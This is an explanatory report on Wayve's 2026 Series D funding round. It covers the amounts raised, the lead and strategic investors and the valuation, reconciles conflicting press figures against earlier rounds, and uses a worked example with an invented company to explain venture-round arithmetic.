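# Wayve's 2026 funding round: size, investors and valuation

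## Wayve and the basic terms of its 2026 financing

Wayve is a London company that makes self-driving software and licenses it to carmakers and ride-hailing fleets. On 25 February 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.2 billion at a post-money valuation of $8.6 billion, which includes the new money. The lead investors were Eclipse of Silicon Valley, Balderton of London, and SoftBank Vision Fund 2, which belongs to the Japanese technology group SoftBank. Wayve (2026) called the round a Series D, which is normally a private company's fourth main funding round.

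Wayve gave a larger figure, $1.5 billion, in the headline of its announcement. That figure includes money that the ride-hailing company Uber has promised to pay only if the two companies' joint plans reach agreed targets. Symcox (2026), in *AMD, Arm & Qualcomm extend Wayve's Series D beyond $1.2bn*, put Uber's conditional part at $300 million. He also reported that the round grew slightly in April, when the chip companies AMD and Arm, along with Qualcomm's investment arm, invested a combined $60 million.

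Wayve did not close a big funding round in the summer of 2026, though coverage from that time can give that impression. On 1 July, Shirouzu wrote in a Reuters feature, *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, that the company had raised $2.8 billion, without giving dates. That is the total Wayve has raised since its founding, including the February round. The same day, Tech.eu's *Wayve undertakes $85M employee tender offer to "retain talent"* (2026) reported that staff would sell some of their own shares. The sale was complete by 8 July, according to *Wayve completes its first transaction on the Private Securities Market* (2026), a statement from LSEG, which owns the London Stock Exchange. The buyers paid the employees, and Wayve received no capital.

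### What Wayve sells

Alex Kendall and Amar Shah founded Wayve in 2017 while working on doctorates in machine learning at Cambridge. The company started in the city and moved to London within about two years, according to *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London*, from Cambridge's Department of Engineering. In spring 2019 it showed a car navigating roads it had never driven before, using only cameras, an ordinary two-dimensional map and a learned driving model. Kendall is still chief executive. The company now employs about 1,200 people and has its headquarters in London, with other offices in California, Vancouver, Japan, Israel and the Stuttgart area.

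Wayve licenses its driving software, the AI Driver, to carmakers. The software runs on the car's own computer and uses data from the car's own sensors, and Wayve supplies tools for adjusting how it drives to suit a particular model or brand. Nissan is due to be the first to sell the software to the public, in driver-assistance systems from its 2027 fiscal year. For robotaxis, which are taxis that need no driver, a carmaker builds a suitable vehicle, Wayve provides the AI Driver, and Uber owns and runs the fleet.

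Wayve argues that licensing lets it expand to many countries without paying for the vehicles. But this makes it dependent on the carmakers and Uber, which decide how many cars carry the software and when. Kendall also has ambitions beyond driving. Wayve calls its field "embodied AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world through a machine, and Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes the company licensing to carmakers first and robot makers later.

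### End-to-end driving

The older way to build a self-driving car divides the job into stages, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Cameras, radar and laser sensors collect data, and a localisation stage compares it with a detailed map to work out exactly where the car is. A perception stage then identifies other vehicles, pedestrians and drivable road. A prediction stage estimates where everything will move over the next several seconds, a planning stage chooses a path, and a control stage turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can test or replace each stage separately, which makes faults easier to trace. The approach is weak in rare situations, because nobody can write a rule for all of them, and it relies on maps that somebody has to keep current.

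End-to-end driving replaces separate hand-coded stages and detailed maps with one learned model that turns sensor data into driving decisions. Engineers train the whole model together, so an error in the final decision leads to corrections all the way back to the first processing of the camera image. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez's account of the industry, training commonly has two phases. The model first learns to copy recorded human driving. The second phase uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results such as wider safety margins, and focuses on unusual cases that are too rare in ordinary recordings. Many of those cases come from simulation.

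"End-to-end" once meant a direct link from camera image to steering command, but the term is now used more loosely. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current systems keep recognisable internal structure, and some also have safety filters. These systems still count as end-to-end because their designers train or tune the parts around the final driving behaviour. Wayve's system seems to be one of these, since Shirouzu describes it as producing a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifying safe paths through it.

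Doing without detailed maps matters most for a licensing business. If the software needs no survey of each city and no code for local road quirks, a carmaker can sell the same system in many countries at once. Wayve's evidence is a 2025 tour in which it drove a single model in more than 500 cities, including 219 from which it had no earlier driving data. Wayve gave no figure in its announcement for how often a human had to take over, so the tour is better evidence of reach than of reliability. Wayve and its largest rival, Alphabet's Waymo, disagree about whether a learned model can be safe enough without hand-written rules alongside it.

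### Levels of automation

The industry grades driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5, using SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. As NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, explains the levels, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed continuously, but the driver must watch the road and is fully responsible. A Level 3 (L3) system does all the driving in set conditions, and the person behind the wheel can look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 (L4) system is fully responsible within a limited area and needs no driver there. Level 5 would mean the same everywhere.

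Wayve plans to start with "L2+", a term companies use for Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel while the car steers, navigates and responds to traffic. The standard has no such grade. "There is no such thing as Level 2-Plus," an interviewee speaking for the standard told the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). Because the driver still supervises, L2+ is classed with ordinary driver assistance, however capable the software seems.

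This distinction matters in news about Wayve, which describes the same software in several ways. In September, Popa (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that Mercedes-Benz will put the AI Driver into production cars within two years, as driving assistance for cities and motorways rather than as autonomy. Earlier that month, Uber and Wayve began what they call Britain's first autonomous rides, in London. The service carries members of the public, but it isn't yet driverless. Lewis (2026) reported in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that a trained, licensed driver sits behind the wheel of each car, ready to take over.

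### How a venture round works

A venture round is a sale of shares in a private company. For example, Fernhill, an invented company that makes warehouse robots, has 8 million shares. The founders hold 6 million, and employees and early backers hold the other 2 million. Fernhill wants $10 million to build a factory.

It finds investors who agree that the company, as it stands before their money arrives, is worth $40 million. This is the pre-money valuation. Dividing it by the 8 million existing shares gives a price of $5 a share. Fernhill then creates 2 million new shares and sells them at that price, and $10 million goes into its bank account. There are now 10 million shares, and 10 million times $5 is $50 million, the post-money valuation. The two valuations always differ by the amount of new money:

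post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

The new investors own 2 million of the 10 million shares, or 20%. Dividing the new money by the post-money valuation ($10 million by $50 million) is a quicker way to get the same answer. A common mistake is to divide by the pre-money valuation, which would give 25%.

| Holder | Shares before | Stake before | Shares after | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
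| Founders | 6 million | 75% | 6 million | 60% |
| Employees and early backers | 2 million | 25% | 2 million | 20% |
| New investors | none | none | 2 million | 20% |
| Total | 8 million | 100% | 10 million | 100% |

The founders have sold no shares, but their stake in the company has dropped from 75% to 60%, which investors call dilution. At $5 a share, their holding is still worth $30 million, because they own a smaller part of a company that now has $10 million more in the bank.

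Fernhill's $50 million valuation applies the share price that a few investors paid, $10 million for a fifth of the company, to all of its shares. Nobody has paid or offered $50 million for the whole company. The count of "all shares" usually includes options that a company has granted or set aside for its staff, which lowers the price of each share for any given pre-money valuation.

Several investors normally share a round. Suppose a venture fund examines Fernhill's accounts, negotiates the price and the contract, and puts in $6 million of the $10 million. That fund is the lead investor, though large rounds can have more than one. Other funds add $3 million on the terms the lead has negotiated, and the last $1 million comes from a supermarket chain that uses Fernhill's robots in its depots. The supermarket is a strategic investor, meaning one that also buys from, sells to or works with the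 company. It may care less about the share price than a fund does, since it also gains from having a healthy supplier and some influence over what that supplier builds next. Its investment is good evidence that it wants the robots, but weaker evidence than the lead's that $5 is the right price for a share.

All of Fernhill's new shares are primary shares, meaning the company creates them and receives the money from their sale. Secondary shares already exist, and the money goes to whoever sells them. If an engineer at Fernhill sells 100,000 of her shares to a fund at $5 each, she receives $500,000, the company receives nothing, and the total stays at 10 million shares. A single round can include both kinds. If the investors had bought 1.5 million new shares and 500,000 existing ones, they would still have spent $10 million and the press might still have reported a $10 million round, but only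 $7.5 million would have gone to the factory fund. The post-money valuation would have been $47.5 million, because the company would have had 9.5 million shares.

Employees of a private company can't simply sell their shares on a stock exchange, so companies sometimes organise a sale for them. A tender offer is an offer to buy existing shares, in this case from staff, usually with a set window and rules on who may sell. Britain has a newer legal framework, the Private Intermittent Securities and Capital Exchange System (PISCES), that permits occasional, regulated trading in the shares of companies that stay private. LSEG explains that on the London Stock Exchange's PISCES market, the company controls how often trading takes place, which investors can take part and how the price forms. Wayve's July sale went through this market. *Latham Advises Wayve on US$85 Million Employee Secondary Share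 Sale* (2026), published by Wayve's lawyers, Latham & Watkins, describes the sale as secondary.

Milestone-based capital is money that an investor promises in advance and pays only when the company meets agreed targets. Suppose the supermarket commits a further $3 million to Fernhill, payable once 100 robots are working in its depots. Fernhill can now announce that it has secured $13 million, though it has only $10 million to spend. The supermarket will pay late if the robots are late, and may never pay if they don't work. The contract must also specify what the supermarket gets in return. If it gets new shares at today's price of $5, Fernhill will issue 600,000 of them on payment, and everyone else's stake will shrink a little further. If the two sides instead agree to set the price when the payment falls due, nobody can calculate today how much of the company the $3 million will buy.

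## How much was raised, in this round and before it

Press reports put Wayve's fundraising at $1.2 billion, $1.26 billion, $1.5 billion or $2.8 billion. All four figures have some basis in what Wayve announced, but they cover different money, and journalists have sometimes confused one with another.

The firmest figure for how much Wayve raised is $1.2 billion, which covers only the February round. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Wayve as the UK Self-Driving Firm Secures US$1.5 Billion* (2026) describes the round as closed, which normally means the investors have signed and paid. Some of the $1.2 billion came from Uber, which bought shares in the round and separately promised more money.

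The $1.26 billion figure includes the $60 million from AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures in April. AutoTechInsight's *Wayve secures $60 million from AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures* treats that money as an extension of the Series D rather than a new round. Doolpa's *Wayve Extends Series D to $1.26B* (2026) gives the combined total.

Wayve wrote that it had "raised" $1.2 billion and "secured" $1.5 billion. The larger total adds Uber's conditional money to the February round. Wayve did not state the amount Uber had promised, but the difference between the totals matches the $300 million that Symcox's report called "potential". The $1.5 billion figure dates from February, so it excludes the April extension. Adding the extension and all of Uber's conditional money to the February round would give $1.56 billion.

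Shirouzu's Reuters feature gives a lifetime total of $2.8 billion. This seems to include the money Uber promised and omit the April funding, though Reuters did not show how it calculated the figure.

| Published figure | February round | April extension | Uber's conditional money | Rounds before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | Yes | No | No | No |
| $1.26 billion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
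| $1.5 billion | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| $2.8 billion | Yes | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

### The first $258 million, 2017 to 2022

Wayve's first funding was a £2.5 million seed round in September 2017, according to *Wayve in a £2.5M round led by Compound VC* (2017), an entry in Nordic 9's database of deals. The entry gives the dollar value as $3.83 million, which looks too high. A pound bought about $1.30 at the time, so the round was worth a little over $3.2 million. That is much closer to the $3.1 million that The Robot Report gave as Wayve's total funding before its Series A.

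The Series A followed on 18 November 2019. Eclipse led the $20 million round, which was to pay for a pilot fleet of self-driving cars in central London, according to UKTN's *Wayve secures $20m Series A funding* (2019). Balderton also took part, as did the seed investors Compound, Fly Ventures and firstminute capital, according to Cambridge's Department of Engineering.

In October 2021 the online grocer Ocado invested £10 million ($13.6 million) in Wayve, alongside a trial of Wayve's software in Ocado's delivery vans. *Wayve Technologies secures £10 million Series A Follow On investment* (UK Tech News, 2021) describes the deal as a follow-on to the Series A. Ocado's investment brought the total Wayve had raised to $60 million, according to Carey's Reuters report, *UK's Ocado invests in Wayve for autonomous grocery deliveries* (2021).

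When Wayve announced its $200 million Series B in January 2022, it put its total raised since founding at over $258 million, which leaves about $58 million for everything earlier. The seed round, the Series A and Ocado's investment add up to only about $37 million, so more than $20 million is missing. Village.do's *Wayve*, a page that collects funding data, lists a further $20 million in August 2020, with Eclipse and Fly Ventures among the investors, which would account for most of the gap. The page is a weak source, because it gives $201 million both as Wayve's total funding and as the size of the January 2022 round alone. Given Wayve's own figures, the company almost certainly did raise another $20 million or so between the Series A and the Series B, but the date and the investors' names depend on the village.do page.

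Eclipse also led the Series B, which it announced on 18 January 2022. The round was ten times the size of the Series A, and Balderton published the $258 million total. Wayve's valuation at that point is unclear. SME Today (2022) quoted Gerard Grech, founding chief executive of the start-up network Tech Nation, as saying that Wayve was "likely" Britain's first new tech unicorn (a private company worth at least $1 billion) of the year. Grech was not involved in the deal, and his "likely" suggests that he was estimating.

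### The Series C and Uber's first investment

Wayve announced a Series C of $1.05 billion on 7 May 2024. UK Tech News' *Wayve Technologies (t/a Wayve) secures £837 million Series C investment* (2024) reports the sum in sterling. SoftBank led the round, Nvidia joined as a new investor and Microsoft invested again, according to Balderton's *Wayve Raises Over $1 Billion to develop embodied AI products* and Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Eclipse Ventures on Wayve’s US$1.05 Billion Series C* (2024). Wayve said it would use the money to develop and launch its first products for production vehicles.

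Wayve's 2024 round brought in about four times as much as the company had raised in its first seven years. It was also a record for venture investment in a European AI company, according to Prakash (2024), in *British Microsoft-backed self-driving startup Wayve raises $1 billion*. She compared it with the $500 million that Germany's Aleph Alpha raised in November 2023 and the $415 million that France's Mistral raised a month later. Prakash reported that Wayve did not disclose its valuation, so there is no official 2024 figure to compare with the $8.6 billion valuation of 2026.

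Published totals from this time disagree slightly. Prakash wrote that Wayve had raised $300 million before the Series C, which would bring the total after it to $1.35 billion. Sifted's *Wayve raises $1bn from NVIDIA and Microsoft in Europe’s largest AI round* (2024) gave a total of $1.26 billion, citing the data company Dealroom. That leaves only $210 million for the earlier rounds, well under Wayve's own count of $258 million, so Dealroom had probably missed some of the earlier funding. (The extended Series D also comes to $1.26 billion, by coincidence.) The company's own figures, $258 million plus $1.05 billion, add up to $1.308 billion, which is the best base for calculating later totals.

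On 29 August 2024 Wayve and Uber announced that Uber would make a strategic investment as an extension of the Series C. They didn't disclose the amount, and Reuters still described it as undisclosed more than a year later. AutoTechInsight's *Wayve secures strategic investment from Uber to further develop autonomous vehicle tech* reported that Wayve had by then raised over $1.3 billion. Wayve had already raised that much by May, so the figure can't be used to work out what Uber paid. AutoTechInsight also wrote that Wayve had raised the money over the past two years, but the total includes funding since 2017.

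| Round | Date | Amount | Led by | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | September 2017 | £2.5 million (about $3.2 million) | Compound | Not disclosed |
| Series A | 18 November 2019 | $20 million | Eclipse | Not disclosed |
| Further investment (aggregator only) | August 2020 | $20 million | Unclear | Not disclosed |
| Series A follow-on | 6 October 2021 | £10 million ($13.6 million) | Ocado, sole named investor | Not disclosed |
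| Series B | 18 January 2022 | $200 million | Eclipse | Not disclosed |
| Series C | 7 May 2024 | $1.05 billion | SoftBank | Not disclosed |
| Series C extension | 29 August 2024 | Not disclosed | Uber, sole named investor | Not disclosed |
| Series D | 25 February 2026 | $1.2 billion | Eclipse, Balderton, SoftBank Vision Fund 2 | $8.6 billion post-money |
| Series D extension | 15 April 2026 | $60 million | AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures | No new official figure |

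About 90% of the money with a known amount arrived in less than two years, between May 2024 and April 2026.

### Where the $2.8 billion comes from

Reuters most likely reached its total by adding the roughly $1.3 billion Wayve had raised before 2026 to the $1.5 billion in Wayve's February headline, which makes $2.8 billion. If so, the total includes up to $300 million that Uber had promised but might never pay.

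This is an inference, and it helps to build the total up one investment at a time.

| Money added | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds up to and including the Series B | Over $258 million | $258 million |
| Series C | $1,050 million | $1,308 million |
| Uber's 2024 investment | Not disclosed | $1,308 million, plus Uber's sum |
| Series D in February | $1,200 million | $2,508 million, plus Uber's sum |
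| April extension | $60 million | $2,568 million, plus Uber's sum |
| Uber's conditional money, if paid in full | $300 million | $2,868 million, plus Uber's sum |

Wayve's disclosed fundraising comes to about $2.57 billion without the conditional money and about $2.87 billion with it. Reuters' figure falls between the two and matches the total calculated from the February headline amount without the April extension.

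Another possible explanation for the $2.8 billion figure is that Wayve had received about that much by July without any of the conditional money. This would require Uber to have invested between $180 million and $280 million in 2024. Nobody has published the size of that investment, so this explanation can't be ruled out, but the simpler one needs only two totals that were already in print.

The employee share sale can't account for the gap. *Wayve staff cash in $85m in UK's first private market share sale* (Young, 2026) puts the sale at $85 million, and mistakenly adding that to the total would bring it to only about $2.65 billion.

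Most readers would take Shirouzu's statement that Wayve had "pulled in" $2.8 billion to mean that the company had received the money. But in April Uber's $300 million was still only potential, and the two companies did not begin carrying passengers in London until September. It is safer to say that Wayve had raised about $2.6 billion by mid-2026, plus whatever Uber paid in 2024. A lifetime total also doesn't show how much cash Wayve has now, since the company has been spending the money since 2017.

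### What Wayve was looking for

On 18 September 2025, five months before announcing the round, Wayve said that it had signed a letter of intent with Nvidia. Such a letter doesn't normally oblige either party to complete a deal, and the purpose of this one was only to "evaluate" a $500 million strategic investment in Wayve's next funding round, in Wayve's words as relayed by *Nvidia eyes new $500m investment in UK autonomous tech group Wayve* (Leggett, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia may invest $500M in Wayve after reported $900M+ Enfabrica deal* (2025) was similarly cautious, and Reuters called the investment "possible".

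Within a month, Highways News' *Wayve 'in talks' with Microsoft and SoftBank to raise $2bn*, relaying a Financial Times report, said without that caution that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced "plans to invest" the $500 million.

Nvidia invested in the February Series D, but Wayve's announcement gives no amount for any single investor. The full $500 million would have been about 42% of the round. So large a share seems unlikely, because Wayve listed Nvidia as a participant and described the round as led by financial investors, and the largest investor usually leads. It's still possible, because a chip supplier might be content to let venture funds negotiate the price.

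On 13 October 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that Wayve was talking to Microsoft and SoftBank, both already shareholders, about raising between $1 billion and $2 billion. The deal could value the company at roughly $8 billion, though the talks were at an early stage and the parties had not set a valuation. Bloomberg's *Wayve in Talks to Raise $2 Billion from Microsoft, SoftBank* (2025) and Reuters' *Microsoft, SoftBank in talks for $2 billion investment in UK's Wayve* (2025) put only the upper figure in their headlines.

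The $1.2 billion raised in February is near the lower end of the $1 billion to $2 billion range reported in October, and the $1.5 billion total that includes Uber's promised money is exactly in the middle. The round could seem $800 million short to a reader who remembered only the headlines. SoftBank's fund was one of three lead investors, and Microsoft took part, along with carmakers, a pension fund and several other institutions that the October reports had not mentioned.

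The round valued Wayve at $8.6 billion with the new money and $7.4 billion without it, close to the $8 billion reported in October. The published accounts don't specify whether the October figure was meant to include new money, so it isn't possible to tell whether the valuation rose or fell during the negotiations.

It is also unclear whether Wayve ever wanted the full $2 billion. In a September 2025 interview, which Highways News reproduced in part, Kendall said the company was "very well capitalised today already". A well-capitalised company can choose to raise less money and sell fewer of its shares. Kendall said Wayve was still raising more because "the investment required to build these foundation models comes ahead of deployment". Foundation models are the large, general driving models that Wayve trains before adapting them for particular cars. He also said that investor interest was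 beyond anything he had experienced, though he was raising money at the time and had an incentive to say so.

### Mistaken figures in the coverage

The largest error appeared on the day of the announcement, when Business Weekly's *Wayve raises fresh Series D cash to boost haul to $8.8bn* (2026) reported that Wayve had raised $8.8 billion in total. The disclosed investments come to about a third of that, even with all of Uber's conditional money. The writer may have confused the total raised with Wayve's valuation, a similar $8.6 billion, although that would not explain the extra $200 million.

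The confusion of pounds and dollars started in Wayve's press release, which quotes Britain's transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, praising "this £1.5bn investment". She evidently meant $1.5 billion. UKTN's *Wayve secures $8.6bn valuation from massive Series D investment* (2026) converts the $1.2 billion round to £888 million, and at the same rate $1.5 billion is about £1.1 billion. Taken literally, Alexander's figure would be about $2 billion, which looks more plausible than it should because it matches the top of the range in the October talks.

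Other reports misdescribe the $1.5 billion. Verdict wrote that the Series D brought Wayve's "total capital secured" to that sum, which sounds like a lifetime total. In April, The Next Web's *AMD, Arm, and Qualcomm invest $60M in Wayve* gave about $1.5 billion as Wayve's total funding "combined with previous rounds". That is too low, because the Series C and Series D alone come to $2.25 billion. The same article gave the Series D as $1.2 billion after the extension, but the extra $60 million had raised it to $1.26 billion.

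BusinessCloud reported after the April extension that Wayve's valuation was "almost $9bn". If the chip companies paid the February share price, their $60 million would have raised the post-money valuation to only $8.66 billion.

The $2.8 billion figure also caused confusion when other outlets repeated it. Within hours of the Reuters feature, the Chinese financial site 中财网 published *Wayve获28亿美元融资 AI自动驾驶获车企青睐* (2026). The headline translates as Wayve obtaining $2.8 billion in financing, as though the company had just closed a round of that size, but the article correctly calls the sum cumulative. As late as 22 September, Musa (2026), in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*, still cited the $1.2 billion Series D from earlier in the year when she described Mercedes-Benz's investment in Wayve.

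## Who led the round and who joined it

Wayve named fourteen investors when it announced the Series D in February, and three more joined in April. Eclipse, Balderton and SoftBank Vision Fund 2 led the round. Five of the other February investors are institutions with no known business with Wayve: Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Baillie Gifford, the British Business Bank, Icehouse Ventures and Schroders Capital. The remaining six, Microsoft, Nvidia, Uber, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis, are strategic investors. Wayve said other institutions also took part but didn't name them.

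### Three leaders that already owned shares

Eclipse, a venture firm that specialises in physical industries, first invested in Wayve in 2019, when it led the Series A. Its partner Seth Winterroth said in Wayve's announcement that end-to-end driving "appeared contrarian" at the time. Eclipse also led the Series B in 2022, and Latham & Watkins advised it on the Series C in 2024, so it seems to have invested in all four rounds from Series A to Series D.

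Balderton says in *Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform* that it also joined the Series A, and Tech.eu (2026) lists it among the Series B investors. Eclipse led both of those rounds. In the 2026 round, Balderton was itself a lead investor, represented by the law firm Weil.

SoftBank first invested later than the other two, when it led the Series C in 2024. It was an existing investor in the 2026 round, though it invested through a different vehicle, Vision Fund 2. Kentaro Matsui, who commented on the investment for SoftBank, holds posts at both the group and the fund's manager.

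Outsiders learn less about a company's worth from a funding round when existing shareholders lead it than when a new investor does. Existing shareholders usually know the business well, but they want a low price for the new shares they buy and a high price for the shares they already own. Which interest is stronger depends on how much they buy.

Suppose an early backer of Fernhill, the invented robot company, holds 800,000 of its 8 million shares, or 10%. Fernhill then raises $10 million at a pre-money valuation of either $40 million or $90 million.

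| The backer puts in | Its stake afterwards, at $40 million | Its stake afterwards, at $90 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 9% |
| $1 million | 10% | 10% |
| $6 million | 20% | 15% |

If the backer buys 10% of the round, it keeps its existing 10% stake in the company at either price. It does better with the lower price if it buys more than 10% of the round, and with the higher price if it buys less.

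The same arithmetic applies to Eclipse, Balderton and SoftBank. Lead investors usually buy a large part of a round, which would have given these three a reason to bargain Wayve's price down. But this is only a presumption, because Wayve hasn't published how much of the company each of them already owned or how much each bought. Venture funds also have a reason to want a high price, which the table leaves out. They report the value of their holdings to their own investors, and a high price in a new round raises the reported value of the shares they bought earlier.

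### What the other institutions add

Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan seems to have had no earlier stake in Wayve and nothing to sell to it, which would mean it had no old shares to mark up and no side business to protect. The plan invests the pensions of 343,000 working and retired teachers and had net assets of C$269.6 billion in mid-2025, according to Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised it on the deal. It invested through Teachers' Venture Growth, a unit that backs mature start-ups. Avid Larizadeh-Duggan, the unit's head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that Wayve's field had "only a handful of serious contenders".

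A pension fund with its own lawyers and a specialist team could have declined, so its acceptance is some evidence that the price was defensible. That doesn't show the fund would have set the same price itself, because investors who follow a lead normally accept the terms the lead has negotiated. The fund also wasn't necessarily risking much by its own standards, since a $100 million investment would be about 0.05% of its assets.

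Baillie Gifford, an Edinburgh fund manager, had already invested in Wayve before this round. Wayve wrote that the round "brings in new investment from" the firm, which is accurate but easy to misread as a first investment. S&P Global names Baillie Gifford among the investors Wayve had attracted by its Series B, and Tech.eu's list for January 2022 also includes it. So it too had an older holding that gained in reported value.

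Schroders Capital is the private-markets arm of the London fund manager Schroders, and Icehouse Ventures is a venture firm in New Zealand, Kendall's home country. Neither is named as a backer in Wayve's earlier rounds, although the public lists for those rounds are incomplete.

The state-owned British Business Bank said it was making larger investments to help promising companies "start, scale, and stay in the UK". It also wanted to encourage British institutions, which it said were too often absent from late funding rounds, to invest alongside it. Those are sensible aims for a state bank, but they could justify paying a price that a purely commercial investor would refuse. *British Business Bank provides GBP 25 million to Wayve* (2026), an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures, treats the purchase as state support and rates it "certainly harmful", the database's label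 for measures that discriminate against foreign businesses.

The bank also had an earlier connection to Wayve, an indirect interest held through Balderton's Fund VI, in which it had invested in 2019.

An MP asked how much private money the bank expected its investment to attract. The business minister Blair McDougall said in a written answer on 12 March that this "was not the primary aim". He added that neither the bank nor his department had tried to assess whether the bank's decision influenced the private investors, so there is no official basis for saying that it did. The bank's money probably made little difference, since three established backers led a round of this size.

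### Who paid how much

The amounts invested are public for two of the fourteen investors. The British Business Bank put in £25 million, which Global Trade Alert converts to $33.7 million. This is one of the bank's largest direct investments. It makes up 2.8% of the round and would buy about 0.4% of Wayve at the post-money valuation.

Icehouse Ventures invested $12.5 million, according to Newstalk ZB's *Wayve looks to bring self-driving cars worldwide after securing $1.5b in capital* (2026). Newstalk ZB, a New Zealand radio station, didn't specify the currency. The amount could be in US dollars, like the article's unlabelled $1.5 billion figure for Wayve, or in New Zealand dollars, which would make it about US$7.5 million.

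| Investor | Published amount | Share of the $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| British Business Bank | £25 million ($33.7 million) | 2.8% |
| Icehouse Ventures | $12.5 million, currency unclear | 0.6% or 1.0% |
| The twelve other named investors, and the unnamed ones | No amounts in Wayve's announcement | About 96% |

For the other 96%, Wayve's announcement lists the investors but not how much each one invested, so a carmaker that put in $5 million would have been listed alongside one that put in $200 million.

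More figures may come from investors that must publish accounts. SoftBank Group is a listed company, and Baillie Gifford manages listed investment trusts that report their holdings. British private companies must give Companies House, the public register, the names of their shareholders and the number of shares each holds. Multiplying an investor's new shares by the round's share price would show how much it invested, unless it holds them through another company.

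The amount Nvidia invested would be the most useful figure to have, because its letter of intent was for $500 million. In October 2026, Butcher (2026), in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*, listed Wayve in Nvidia's British portfolio but gave no sum. It would be wrong to report either that Nvidia invested $500 million in Wayve or that it backed out.

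### The investors that do business with Wayve

Wayve trains its AI Driver on huge quantities of driving data, which takes thousands of specialised chips, and it rents much of that computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft was already a shareholder by the Series B in 2022, according to the University of Auckland's *Wayve raises $200m in investment towards next-generation autonomous vehicles* (2022). In 2024, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International quoted a Microsoft executive describing a wider offer that included software for developers and for managing data. In February 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of helping Wayve "through our partnership and investment", without distinguishing between the two.

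Leggett reported that Nvidia has worked with Wayve since 2018, six years before it became a shareholder. Wayve trains its driving model on Nvidia's data-centre chips and runs the finished software on Nvidia's in-car computers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Wayve built its current generation of software on Nvidia's Drive Orin and Drive Thor, and by September 2025 it was preparing a version that it hoped would reach Level 4 on the AGX Thor chip. The robotaxi prototype that Nissan showed in March 2026 carries two of these processors.

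Nvidia also competes with Wayve by selling carmakers its own driving software, Drive AV. Nvidia says Drive AV supports supervised driving between any two points and cars prepared for Level 4. Mercedes-Benz uses it in the new S-Class. On 16 October 2026, less than a month after signing its production agreement with Wayve, Mercedes-Benz extended its partnership with Nvidia to develop more advanced assistance and automated driving (Nordqvist, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*). Nvidia can back a competitor because it may sell the chips whichever software the carmaker picks.

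The three carmakers are customers for Wayve's software. Nissan signed its production contract in 2025, before it became a shareholder. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot, Fiat and other brands, invested before agreeing to use the software in May 2026, and said the agreement "builds on" that investment. Stellantis had earlier abandoned an expensive attempt to develop self-driving cars, according to Reuters, and licensing from Wayve gives it another way to get the technology.

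Mercedes-Benz followed the same order as Stellantis, investing in February and signing in September. Its deal was Wayve's third for consumer cars in nine months, by Musa's count, and all three customers are now shareholders. But Mercedes-Benz hasn't committed to Wayve alone. Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, counts three separate driving systems at the company. A small stake is a way for a carmaker in that position to keep Wayve as an option.

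Uber, a shareholder since 2024, bought shares in the Series D as well as promising more money if its robotaxi plans with Wayve succeed.

### The April extension

On 15 April 2026, Wayve said that AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures had invested a further $60 million (Sharecast News, 2026), which added 5% to the February round. Wayve didn't say how much each had invested. An equal split would be $20 million each, a very small amount for companies of their size.

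The money is for adapting the AI Driver to more kinds of in-car computer and continuing to put it into production vehicles, according to Awan (2026), in *AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures invest US$60m in Wayve*. The partners also plan to market the results together. Kendall explained that carmakers "need design choice and supply chain flexibility".

Moving a driving model to a new chip takes a lot of work. Engineers train the model in data centres, which have far more memory and electricity than a car's computer. In the car, the model must turn each new set of camera images into a decision within a fraction of a second. So the engineers shrink the model, often by storing its numbers less precisely, and convert it into instructions for the particular chip. Then they test it again, because either change can alter how the car drives. Chipmakers supply different tools for this work, and engineers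 have to redo much of it for each chipmaker.

Carmakers choose their chips years before a model goes on sale, and few would redesign a car's electronics to suit one software supplier. If the AI Driver ran only on Nvidia's hardware, Wayve would lose every carmaker that had chosen Qualcomm's and would depend on a company that sells competing software. Awan reported that Wayve designed the AI Driver to run on a wide range of vehicle platforms and configurations. Backing from Nvidia's competitors makes that claim more believable to carmakers, because those competitors' engineers have a reason to help Wayve.

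The chipmakers also gain, because a chip is easier to sell when good driving software already runs on it. Qualcomm had the most definite plan. In March it had agreed with Wayve to offer carmakers the AI Driver preinstalled on Snapdragon Ride, Qualcomm's computer for driving systems, together with Qualcomm's safety software. Carmakers that bought the package would have less integration work to do.

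Unlike AMD and Qualcomm, Arm earns most of its money by licensing processor designs to other chip companies, so it can benefit whichever of its customers wins the order. SoftBank is Arm's major shareholder, as Business Weekly pointed out in its report on the February round. Because SoftBank had already co-led the round, Arm's investment adds little evidence of independent confidence in Wayve.

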